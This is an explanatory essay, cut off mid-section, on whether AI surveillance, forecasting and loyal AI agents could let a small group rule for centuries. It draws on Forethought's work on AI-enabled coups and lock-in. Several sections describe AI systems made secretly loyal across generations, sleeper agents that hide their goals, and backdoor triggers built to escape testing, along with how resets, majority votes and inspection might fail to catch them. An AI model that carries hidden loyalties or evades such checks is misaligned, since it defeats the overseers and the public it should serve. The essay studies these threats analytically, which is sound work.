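# Can AI forecasting and monitoring keep a small group in control for centuries?

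## What the question asks and how an answer can be measured

AI governance researchers disagree about whether advanced AI could keep a small group in power far longer than any past ruler has lasted. A small group here means a person, a faction, a company's leadership or a ruling circle that can make decisions without the consent of the wider population.

Suppose twelve people run a country of fifty million. Their AI systems read every message, recognise every face that passes a camera, and accurately estimate the odds of the next strike, mutiny or bank run. How long the twelve can stay in charge depends on which of these abilities they need and on what counts as still being in charge.

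### Taking power and keeping it

Taking power is an event, and *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes one way it could happen. The study is by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI. In the scenario, amid rising tension with a rival country, a military buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for cases where the two conflict. Later the head of state gives them an illegal order, and they obey. The force need not be large, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

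Keeping power has no such end point. Thirty years later, the ruler still has to find a successor or a way of not needing one, get through recessions and bad harvests, and notice when a general begins to have doubts. Forethought adds that coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely by using AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals. That is a separate claim, because a coup needs a lead over everyone else for only a few days or weeks, while indefinite rule needs the lead to last and the AI systems to stay loyal. Evidence that AI makes coups easier is therefore weak evidence that the winners will last. It may even suggest a shorter rule, since a ruler who took power easily has to fear that somebody else will do the same.

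### Monitoring, forecasting and steering

Monitoring means observing what people, organisations and machines are doing now. An AI system that goes through officers' phone records and finds three colonels meeting at night is monitoring. Forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events, such as a 15% chance that the northern garrison will mutiny within a year. Steering means intervening to make a chosen outcome more likely. A ruler who raises the garrison's pay and posts the colonels to three different provinces is steering.

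A ruler can have one of these without the others. He may foresee a drought but have no grain to hand out, or he may prevent a mutiny by raising every soldier's pay without knowing who was disloyal. Much control also requires little forecasting. A thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees by measuring each deviation and correcting it, without predicting the weather. A government that catches every plot at the planning stage works the same way. This "detect-and-respond control" fails against dangers that do their damage before anyone can respond, such as a fast-spreading engineered virus, so controlling those requires some foresight.

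Researchers disagree about how much of each ability a ruler needs. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It describes a dominant institution with unchallenged military and economic superiority and AI agents that reliably serve it. The paper suggests that such an institution might need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle space. It could ignore most of what most people do. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a case in which the rulers steer the population by designing its preferences, and need no surveillance because they know that nobody will rebel.

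So a proof that nobody can forecast politics fifty years ahead would rule out a plan that relied on such forecasts, but it would count much less against a regime that watched closely and reacted fast.

### How long, and what has to last

"A long time" can mean the decades of a leader's life. It can mean centuries, long enough that the founders will have died unless medicine greatly extends their lives. It can also mean a period with no foreseeable end; *AGI and Lock-in* refers to millions of years. The dangers differ with the timescale. A ruler who wants thirty years in power must worry about plots and illness. Over several centuries, successions matter more, and over a million years, so do events that happen once in ten thousand years.

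"A 30% chance of lasting 500 years" means nothing until one knows whether the same people, the same organisation or the same goals are meant to last. The people who wrote the United States Constitution are long dead, but Forethought observes that their liberal values have persisted, in modified but recognisable form, for about 250 years. An organisation can also survive while its goals change. The economist Bryan Caplan, whose work Forethought cites, argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change under the communist parties of the Soviet Union and China. *Persistent Path-Dependence* treats the survival of values as much more important than the survival of a particular person or regime, though someone living under the regime might well rank them the other way round.

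The term for the longest timescale is lock-in, a state in which an important feature of society has become very unlikely to change for a very long time. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* dates lock-in by a drop in uncertainty. Beforehand, the feature's long-run outcome is notably unclear, and afterwards far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability. The philosopher Toby Ord's earlier definition, in *The Precipice* (2020), is based instead on what people are able to do. He defined lock-in as the point when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change".

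The two definitions treat a dictator who could call free elections tomorrow, but never will, differently. Under Ord's wording, whether this is lock-in depends on whether the dictator's own power to change things counts. Under the other definition, it is lock-in if a very well-informed observer who had watched millions of similar civilisations would bet heavily against the elections. This second definition makes lock-in a matter of probability, which can be measured over time in a convenient unit.

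### The arithmetic of survival

We can measure how durable a regime or institution is by its hazard rate, which is the chance that it ends in a given year if it has survived until then. If the hazard rate h is the same every year, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − h)^T. At 1% a year, a regime has a 99% chance of surviving the first year and about a 98% chance (99% of 99%) of surviving the first two.

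| Chance of ending each year | Survives 30 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 0.6% | practically nil |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.07% | 98% | 93% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime's chance of ending must be about 0.07% a year, or one ending every 1,440 years on average. A regime with a 1% chance of ending each year looks stable to the people living under it but has almost no chance of lasting that long.

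People are bad at compounding yearly risks over long periods. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, use the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over a century. Some forecasters add the yearly chances and get 100%, while others average them and conclude that the risk for the whole century is 1%.

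A hazard rate also combines every threat that could end the regime, so eliminating one threat does little to raise the chance of lasting a thousand years. If the 1% hazard came in equal parts from coups, invasion, failed succession and economic collapse, and AI eliminated coups completely, the hazard would fall to 0.75% and the chance of lasting a thousand years would rise from 0.004% to 0.05%. Even if AI eliminated three of the four threats, that chance would be 8%.

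The formula assumes that the rate is constant and that years are independent, but neither is true of real regimes. Risk may be concentrated in certain years, such as those when the leader changes. If a regime has a 0.1% chance of collapse in an ordinary year and a 20% chance at each change of leader, every thirty years, its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 0.02%, compared with 37% if its leaders never had to be replaced. The rate may also fall over time if rulers use each secure decade to make the next one safer, which *Persistent Path-Dependence* calls "lock-in escape velocity".

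Uncertainty about the rate matters even more. Suppose a new regime is equally likely to be fragile, with a hazard of 2%, or sturdy, with a hazard of 0.1%. A fragile regime has practically no chance of surviving a thousand years and a sturdy one has a 37% chance, so the overall chance is about 18%. Putting the average hazard of 1.05% into the formula instead gives 0.003%, which is thousands of times too low. At long horizons, the answer depends almost entirely on how probable the sturdy kind is. We can't get that probability from an average over past regimes, because the dispute is about whether AI would create a kind of regime that has never existed.

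### Scoring a forecast

Rulers who rely on forecasts need to know how good those forecasts are, as does anyone assessing whether the rulers can stay in power. A single outcome rarely shows that a forecast probability was wrong, since events with a 30% chance happen quite often. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, usually with the Brier score, for which lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

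Suppose two advisers forecast whether the northern garrison will mutiny this year and whether the harvest will fail. The garrison stays quiet and the harvest fails. The first adviser gave the mutiny a 10% chance and the harvest failure 80%, which score 0.01 and 0.04, for an average of 0.025. The second gave 90% and 80%, which score 0.81 and 0.04, for an average of 0.425. That is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always answering 50%. Because errors are squared, the second adviser's large error on the garrison adds about twenty times as much to the score as the small error on the harvest.

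Calibration is a separate measure. An adviser is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, those given a 60% chance about six times in ten, and so on. Checking this takes many questions. Calibration alone is also not enough because, as Tetlock and colleagues point out, someone who always answers with the base rate (how common the event is overall) can be well calibrated with no skill at telling one case from another.

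This matters a good deal when events are rare. If ten of 1,000 garrisons will mutiny, an adviser who gives each a 1% chance of mutiny is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.0099, but cannot tell the ruler where to send loyal troops. Another adviser gives fifteen garrisons a 60% chance, and nine of them mutiny. This adviser gives the rest 0.1%, and one of them mutinies. The second adviser is equally well calibrated and far more useful, yet the score improves only to 0.0046, and the tenth mutiny still comes as a surprise. The Brier score averages all errors, but a ruler may survive hundreds of small errors and then lose power because of a single large one.

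### AI agents at the end of 2026

*AGI and Lock-in* assumes AI of roughly human ability in all areas, but not superintelligence. Today's agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, are strong but uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Agents do less well where no automatic check can tell a good answer from a bad one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had models design new tests of AI ability and considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models had improved markedly within a year. Hong tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none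 met the group's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

The number of AI agents is less of an obstacle. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that up to nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models, or about one for every four people alive. A ruler might be able to staff an enormous surveillance operation some time before having AI fit to judge how to respond to its findings.

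### The kinds of evidence

Nobody can run a thousand-year experiment, so all the evidence is indirect. Feasibility arguments address what a group could do with sufficiently advanced AI, but not how likely anyone is to do it. Theoretical limits on predicting societies can be exact, but they apply to simplified models that may not fit a real country. Theories of what rulers can learn and steer are based largely on states that depended on frightened human subordinates, whom AI might replace. Experiments on predicting individual lives and popular success test the data and methods available at the time, and better data might improve the predictions.

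Forecasting tournaments measure accuracy reliably, but few test forecasts that reach far ahead. The 25-year forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues analysed came from only 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, on a scale so coarse that 65% of the answers were zero. Early-warning models for protests, coups and war are built on data that include few coups and wars. Field studies of surveillance cover real police forces and citizens, but only over years or decades. Statistics on how long regimes last cover many cases, but none of those regimes had AGI. Case histories of state planning give the most detail about how control works and fails, but historians choose striking cases, so the histories can't be used to estimate how often either happens.

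## The argument that AI could make a small group's control last

The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. Nazi Germany lost a world war after twelve years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy after Mao. In his essay "The Totalitarian Threat", which he excerpted in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, Bryan Caplan asked whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

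Caplan argued that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each new set of leaders is as committed as the last. If freer countries exist, the regime has to let its rising officials learn from them or fall behind, but what the officials see abroad demoralises them. Caplan concluded that the main technological danger is anything that solves this succession problem, and that the main political danger is movement towards world government, since a world government would have no freer neighbours. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the technologies Caplan had in mind: better surveillance, the engineering of people's behaviour, and longer lives for leaders.

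Longer lives alone might not prolong a dictator's rule much. Forethought cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators lose power for other reasons first.

### What the argument takes for granted

Caplan was thinking of human successors, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would let a regime do without them. They say a dominant institution could store its goals without loss, staff itself with AI agents that stay loyal to those goals, survive natural disasters, and watch everyone who might threaten it. It could then pursue its goals for at least millions of years.

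The paper claims only that this is feasible. It says little about how likely it is, and it allows that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals they could never change. The argument also assumes that the institution already has unchallenged military and economic superiority. In the paper's scenario, a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set the institution up, which is very different from twelve people controlling a country of fifty million.

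The argument also makes the large assumption that somebody has solved the alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a solution is likely with enough time and effort, but they don't predict that anyone will find it in time. They call their claims about storage and outside threats solid, but they are less sure of their claims about loyalty.

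The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that any group would reach such a dominant position. He was reviewing *What We Owe the Future*, a book by the philosopher William MacAskill that makes much the same argument. Hanson points out that being immortal does not make anyone powerful, and that it is easy to imagine immortal AI systems that go on competing. The only route to domination he finds in the book is a single AI that improves itself so fast that it outpaces everyone else, and he is sceptical of that.

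MacAskill suggests further routes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. Once AI speeds up AI research, a country with a small lead could soon have a decisive one. A group could also hold its own country indefinitely, without dominating the world, if defending territory became far easier than attacking it. The first route is close to the runaway lead that Hanson doubts. On the second, MacAskill notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them. A group that ruled one country among many would also face Caplan's dilemma, and it could not safely stop developing new technology.

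### Storing a goal without loss

A text can last for thousands of years, but it won't cover every question that comes up later. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of gene editing. Forethought argues that with AGI, an institution could store whole minds and start one up whenever a hard case arose. These might be AI systems that had spent a long time learning what the founders wanted, or digital copies of the founders' brains if that technology arrives.

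Keeping the stored mind free of errors is the easy part. If each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, keeping three copies and using the majority value cuts the chance of error to 0.03%, and keeping five cuts it to 0.001%. Running a program reliably also takes extra hardware, but the amount needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a trillion steps to a million trillion raises it by about half. The method assumes that errors occur independently in each copy, so the copies should be kept far apart.

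Hanson objects that firms, cities and nations are also roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly, and that software is immortal too but "consistently rots". The software comparison weakens the argument less than it seems to. A thirty-year-old program usually fails because the machines and data around it have changed, while the program has stayed the same. A goal can likewise survive intact, but somebody still has to apply it to a changed world. A mind stored in 2040 and woken in 2340, for example, might have to decide whether some new kind of being counts as a citizen.

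Forethought's answer is that the institution could run many copies of the stored mind, tell each one the facts in a different order, and let them compare conclusions. If their conclusions depend on the order, something irrelevant is influencing them. A copy that knows less can also check a summary of the verdict and object if it breaks a rule the founders never wanted broken. When the copies can't agree, the institution can pick a mediocre but safe option and keep the troublesome argument away from its AI systems in future. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy, and then technology, so that no unfamiliar cases arise. That would work for an institution with no rivals, but it would greatly harm everyone living under it.

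### Replacing the people a ruler needs

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators have always needed other people. Soldiers, officials and workers can refuse to cooperate, and their reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power. If AI systems and robots could do all of these people's work, a general strike would not stop the economy, and the army would have no human soldiers who could change sides. A coup leader could even replace the allies who had helped in the coup.

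Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar quote a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. A force of 100,000 robots working day and night would cost about $16 billion a year at $18 an hour, and less than $1 billion at $1. The robots would also have to match human soldiers and workers, which the three researchers say would take significant technological progress.

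Replacing people with AI systems helps a ruler only if those systems stay loyal. They could become disloyal through value drift, a gradual and unintended change in the goals that an AI system or institution pursues. An AI has to learn new facts and habits to do its job, and this learning might change its goals if they are mixed in with everything else it knows, as they seem to be in humans.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* suggests several defences that could apply to an AI commanding the northern garrison. Before it took command, testers would put it through simulated mutinies and illegal orders. Every week, technicians would restore it to the version that passed the tests. When a task required a longer memory, a second AI with less exposure to the garrison's affairs would have to approve its important orders. Several AI commanders with slightly different experience would judge each serious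 question separately, and the majority would decide. Other AI systems would inspect its internal computations for signs that its goals had changed.

These defences work best against random faults. A majority vote corrects one commander that has drifted, but it doesn't protect against an argument that would persuade every copy. Similarly, each weekly reset would restore any hidden flaw in the original version.

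Tests can also miss a trigger for bad behavior. An AI could behave perfectly until it was shown the two prime factors of a particular enormous number. It could quickly check the factors by multiplying them, but the testers couldn't find them and so could never run that test. Forethought proposes supervising an AI whenever it receives a kind of input that nobody could have tested. Forethought also relies on transparency, the ability to read an AI's goals from its internal workings.

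### Whether today's AI could be trusted with the job

In 2023 Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conceded that people knew less about predicting and controlling advanced AI systems than about predicting and controlling one another. Methods for aligning and inspecting AI systems are still imperfect. By 2025, researchers had shown they could build "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their goals until they have a chance to act on them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described these agents' deception as basic and easy to discover, but expected more advanced versions to be much harder to find.

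A ruler would have particular reason to worry about this. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, the head of an AI company orders its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to that person. Each generation does the same to the next, until secretly loyal systems are running the army. The scenario describes how someone could seize power, but the method would work equally well against a ruler defended entirely by machines that someone else had designed.

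*AGI and Lock-in* partly answers this by arguing that a dominant institution needs to solve only an easier version of the alignment problem. Human-level AI would be enough. Because the institution could ban rival AI systems, its own could be slow and expensive, and it could spend years studying each design. It could also tolerate small errors. An AI that enforced a ban on weapons of mass destruction could misjudge a few borderline cases and still stop every serious attempt.

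But the easier version is available only once the institution is dominant. *AI-Enabled Coups* predicts that military competition will push governments to deploy AI before testing it properly. The winning group may therefore owe its victory to hastily built systems, and it would need those same systems to protect it while it built better ones. If those systems are secretly disloyal, the group may never get the chance to replace them.

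Forethought thinks that if nobody solves alignment, the likely result is a world ruled by AI systems with goals nobody intended. In that world, neither the small group nor anyone else would be in control.

### Surviving disasters

An institution that kept copies of its software and supplies all over the world could recover from any local disaster, so only a global one could destroy it. Forethought cites Toby Ord's estimate that there is about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century that natural causes will lead to human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

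At that rate, humanity would have a 99.9% chance of surviving a thousand years but only a 37% chance of surviving a million. AI systems should be more likely to survive. A pandemic would not affect them. Asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions kill worldwide mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun, and machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled.

However, it might well kill the rulers. This premise is perhaps the safest of the four, but it covers only the survival of the institution and its goals. The twelve people at the top would still need shelter and medical care.

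### Watching everyone

Forethought argues that a dominant institution could, if necessary, assign a loyal AI of human ability to watch each person all the time. The paper's cost estimate starts from computing prices in 2022, when eight high-end chips rented for about $10 an hour. Together they could perform between 10^15 and 10^16 operations a second, probably at least as many as a human brain. At $10 an hour, watching one person would cost $87,600 a year. Watching fifty million people, about the population of South Korea, would cost $4.4 trillion a year, more than twice what that country produces.

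But computing gets cheaper. Forethought estimates that its price has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. If prices have kept falling at those rates, the same computing would cost about $1 to $5 an hour in 2026.

| Cost of a watcher per hour | One person for a year | Fifty million people for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 (2022 price) | $87,600 | $4.4 trillion |
| $4.90 (2026, if prices fell slowly) | $43,000 | $2.1 trillion |
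| $1.02 (2026, if prices fell fast) | $9,000 | $450 billion |
| 1.6 cents | $140 | $7 billion |

Even at the lowest 2026 price, constant monitoring would take about a quarter of the output of an economy like South Korea's. It would be cheap at 1.6 cents an hour, a price that would be reached in about 2033 if prices fall at the fast rate, or about 2058 at the slow rate. The calculation assumes that the monitoring AI needs no more computing than a brain does. It also counts only the cost of computing, not the cost of cameras or of the officials who would have to deal with false alarms.

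The $140 in the last row comes from a cheaper design by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Forethought cites on the need for surveillance. In 2019 Bostrom considered a hypothetical technology that would make it easy for one person to destroy a city. Deterrence would fail against anyone willing to die, so the state would have to catch people while they were still preparing. Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a tag round the neck with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who could question the wearer or send the police. If this cost about $140 a person each year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of world output. Most of the saving comes from using a simple AI for nearly all the watching and reserving more expensive review for the few cases it flags.

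Bostrom acknowledged that such a system could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. Caplan had raised a similar concern earlier, warning at Econlib (2008) that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government, which could then turn totalitarian. A group that wanted total surveillance might not have to impose it by force if people were frightened enough to ask for it.

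### How much a ruler would have to control

Forethought doubts that a dominant institution would need to watch everyone so closely, since the main threats are rival armies, weapons of mass destruction and escape into space. A rival army would have to be enormous and would be hard to hide. An attack would have to be worldwide to destroy every copy of the institution. A colony in space could grow until it became a threat, but there would be nowhere to found one once the institution had claimed all the territory within reach.

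The institution might also need to control ideas, though Forethought thinks this is less likely. Human regimes censor because their supporters might be persuaded to turn against them, but loyal AI systems would not be. The institution would need to censor if certain arguments could corrupt its AI systems, or if it depended on an old, trusted kind of AI and someone else might invent a better one.

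Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are least sure about computer security. A world run from one centre might be vulnerable to a single devastating hack in a way that a divided world is not. Monitoring AI systems is also harder than monitoring people, because a watcher may not understand what a more capable AI is doing. The institution would have to stay at the front of AI research or ban any AI more capable than its own.

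### How little forecasting this requires

The argument so far relies on detect-and-respond control, which doesn't require knowing what society will be like in fifty years. The institution corrects a digit when it sees that the copies differ, resets a commander who fails a test, and intervenes if someone starts building a weapon. Forethought expects this kind of control to improve with practice, since the institution can guard against repeating each mistake it notices. It depends on a margin of superiority large enough that no single mistake is fatal.

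The institution would still need some modest foresight. Testers would have to think of the situations an AI might meet. Watchers would have to recognise that a set of purchases could lead to a bomb in a few months. The founders would also have to avoid irreversible mistakes, such as writing down the wrong goals and then building a machine to defend them.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill gives forecasting a larger role. He expects advanced AI to model complex systems more precisely and predict further ahead, so leaders would rarely lose power through a mistake. Better forecasting would help a ruler, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument doesn't depend on it. Evidence that AI agents can't be kept loyal, or that a determined conspiracy can hide from any amount of monitoring, would damage their case.

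### A hazard that keeps falling

A group would not have to solve all these problems at once. MacAskill describes leaders who are likely to stay in power for ten years and use that time to make another twenty years likely, then another forty. He thinks it may already be possible to reach this "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of ending in its first decade, and that this chance halves every decade after that. Its chance of never ending is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, or about 81%. Most of the risk is in the early decades, so a regime that survives its first fifty years has a better than 99% chance of lasting forever.

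| Chance of ending in each decade | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 35% | 0.003% | 0% |
| Starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each decade | 51% | 36% | 36% |
| Starts at 10% and halves each decade | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Halves each decade, but never drops below 0.1% | 81% | 74% | 0% |

The last row shows the effect of failing to remove every source of risk. A risk floor of 0.1% a decade has little effect on survival over a thousand years, but makes survival practically impossible over a million. A regime has a chance of lasting forever only if the hazards of all its future decades add up to a finite number.

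For a regime to last, each of MacAskill's stages has to be safer than the one before, as well as longer. If "likely" means 90% at every stage, a regime has a 48% chance of getting through the first seven, which take 1,270 years, and the chance keeps shrinking towards zero with each further stage.

The chance that control lasts also depends on the level of risk at the start. Forethought observes that AGI could speed up wars and shifts of power along with everything else, so people might see a great deal of turmoil in a single year. Suppose the first decade carried as much risk as a century at 1% a year, which is a 63% chance that the group's control would end. If that chance then halved each decade, the chance of control never ending would be about 18%. The turmoil would also give rulers a strong motive to invest in stability, since they might need it just to stay in power for their natural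 lives.

Nobody knows whether a real regime's hazard would fall like this. New surveillance and more reliable AI would lower it, but the people in charge might pose a risk that technology can't remove.

### The people at the top

A machine that preserves goals does not necessarily keep the group itself the same, because people's values change as they age, face pressure from others, and meet new arguments. As Hanson says, this happens within a single lifetime, so rulers who lived for a thousand years would have more time to change.

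MacAskill replies that people may one day be able to edit their own minds. A zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt, or a party member could prove loyalty by making it permanent. Some people would probably do it, especially under social pressure. It is less clear whether the most powerful people in the world would accept such an operation, since they would have the most to lose if it went wrong and the least need to prove themselves.

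The group could also split. Suppose that in any year each of the twelve rulers has a 1% chance of trying to get rid of the others. The chance that at least one of them tries is then about 11% a year. AI systems loyal to "the group" would need a rule for what to do when its members gave conflicting orders. Better lie detection might reduce the risk of a split, since 80,000 Hours expects it could help a regime remove anyone who is not a true believer. A purge that left one person in charge might also reduce the risk, but any of the other eleven could attempt the same purge.

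MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a reason to doubt that the copies would get along. People want things for themselves, and each copy would care about its own happiness, so the copies might distrust one another. This is one reason Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman prefer AI systems designed from scratch, which need not have interests of their own.

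The twelve could instead write a constitution and have AI enforce it. In MacAskill's version, the original AI would be reloaded from time to time to check that later ones still follow the text. But if the AI enforces the constitution against everyone, including the twelve, they have given up control and only their original decision lasts. If they keep the power to amend it, the arrangement is only as stable as their agreement with each other.

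Rulers can also change their minds. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might later give up power, or think hard about what is right. But he thinks a dictator may well want to keep power permanently, and is less likely to reflect deeply if they never have to listen to anyone who disagrees. Even a small yearly chance of stepping down adds up, however. If a ruler who never aged had a 0.1% chance each year of deciding to step down, and nothing else could end the regime, the regime would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

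### From feasible to likely

Caplan, writing at Econlib, estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would arise within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. He admitted that the estimate involved guesswork and said he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger.

A more recent article, 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*, puts the chance below 1% over roughly the next century, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Its inputs include a 5% chance that a dictator who tried to entrench their rule for good would succeed if the technology allowed it. The figure is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist.

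The two estimates are closer than they look, because Caplan's 5% comes to about 0.5% per century if it is spread evenly over ten centuries. But Caplan was writing in 2008 about a danger that might arise at any point in a thousand years. 80,000 Hours links most or all of the plausible ways it could arise to advanced AI, so if such AI comes soon, much of the risk would fall within the next few decades.

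## Theoretical limits on predicting societies

More intelligence may not bring the better forecasts MacAskill expects if the society itself is what makes prediction hard. Meteorologists, philosophers, economists and sociologists have given five reasons why a society might remain unpredictable to any forecaster. Each reason is sound within a simple model, but a ruler has some way around each one.

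### Errors that keep doubling

Suppose the twelve rulers want to forecast what share of the army is disloyal. Today's estimate is off by 0.1 percentage points, the error doubles every month, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches 50 points, which takes nine months. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend this to nineteen months, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. In general, an error that starts at e and doubles every d months reaches a limit L after d × log₂(L/e) months.

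| Starting error | Useful forecast if errors double monthly | Useful forecast if errors double every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 9 months | 45 years |
| A thousand times smaller | 19 months | 95 years |
| A million times smaller | 29 months | 144 years |

If forecast errors doubled every month, rulers who wanted to see fifty years ahead would need a starting error about 10^180 times smaller than the largest error they could tolerate. For comparison, the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. If errors doubled every five years, the starting error would need to be only about 1,000 times smaller, and ordinary measurements would be enough. Nobody knows how fast errors grow in politics, and the rate may differ from one part of it to another. A rumour can change a city in a day, for example, while the average age of its residents changes slowly.

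Weather is the best-studied case of limits on prediction. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on forecasts to a 1966 study, in which errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, making the starting conditions ten times more accurate should add more than sixteen days to a forecast. But a 2019 study cited in the paper found that the same improvement would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to only about fifteen days in total.

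The shortfall arises because the smallest errors grow fastest. A mistake about one cloud spreads within hours to the forecast of the storm around it. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared physics-based weather models with AI ones and found that the tiniest errors in the physics-based models grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Each further gain in precision therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before, and even near-perfect instruments could not extend it past a certain limit. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect.

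The same two papers show why the limit on forecasting may be less firm than it looks. Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of an AI weather model until its forecasts matched what had happened, and the adjusted forecasts had some skill up to 33 days ahead. Because this method required knowing the later weather, they showed that such starting conditions exist, but not whether a forecaster could find them in time.

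Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that AI weather models mostly lack the butterfly effect, and forecast well partly for that reason. The models' training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so the models learn the average effect of those motions without their errors. In one family of models, the version that moved forward a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moved an hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days. Some of that gap may arise because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add an error. But a simplified model of the atmosphere showed the same pattern, with forecasts about seven times worse when the networks were trained on every small motion at every moment.

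A ruler might likewise forecast bread prices or desertion rates better without modelling every citizen, and recording everything about everyone might not improve a long-range forecast. Averages are less useful for predicting a coup that starts with three colonels. For that, rulers can make short-range forecasts and update them regularly with new measurements, because a forecast of next week can still be accurate even if errors grow over time.

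### Discoveries nobody has made yet

The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* that nobody can predict the course of history. As McDonough (2021) explains in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, Popper reasoned that new knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can scientifically predict what people will come to know, because anyone who could describe a discovery in full would already have made it. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply and mass starvation to follow, but he could not allow for farming methods that people had yet to invent.

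Popper meant this to cover every scientific predictor, "human or otherwise" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*). If an AI could write down today everything it will have worked out by next year, it would already have worked it out.

Popper's conclusion still leaves room for some kinds of prediction. He conceded that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, such as a shortage if the government caps the price of bread. Without knowing the cure for a disease, a forecaster can also give a 70% chance that someone will find it within ten years. Popper's reasoning is about predicting one's own discoveries. If the rulers' AI were ten years ahead of every public laboratory, it could roughly predict what those laboratories were about to find, but not what it would find next itself.

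A ruler could also stop research by using the methods Popper listed to show that progress depends on institutions. *Popper's Institutional Turn* (2017) quotes his list: closing or controlling laboratories, suppressing journals, conferences and universities, then books and writing, and finally speech.

Popper thought that long-range prophecy works only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", such as the solar system, where astronomers can predict eclipses. A country without research would be closer to stationary, but it would not be isolated while people abroad were still inventing things, so only a world government might meet all three conditions. Its rulers would also have to stop their own AI from learning.

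Recurrence is even harder to achieve. Harvests recur every year, but a succession struggle depends on who happens to be alive. People would also keep learning small things that matter. A ban on laboratories would not stop a group of colonels from discovering that the cameras don't cover the boiler room. Halting research would therefore greatly weaken Popper's argument when it is applied to a dominant institution, but very little when it is applied to a group with rivals.

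### Forecasts that change what they predict

Marx predicted that workers would overthrow capitalism, and McDonough points out that capitalists could read the prediction and improve conditions in time to prevent a revolution. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that such reactions make economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority changes what people do.

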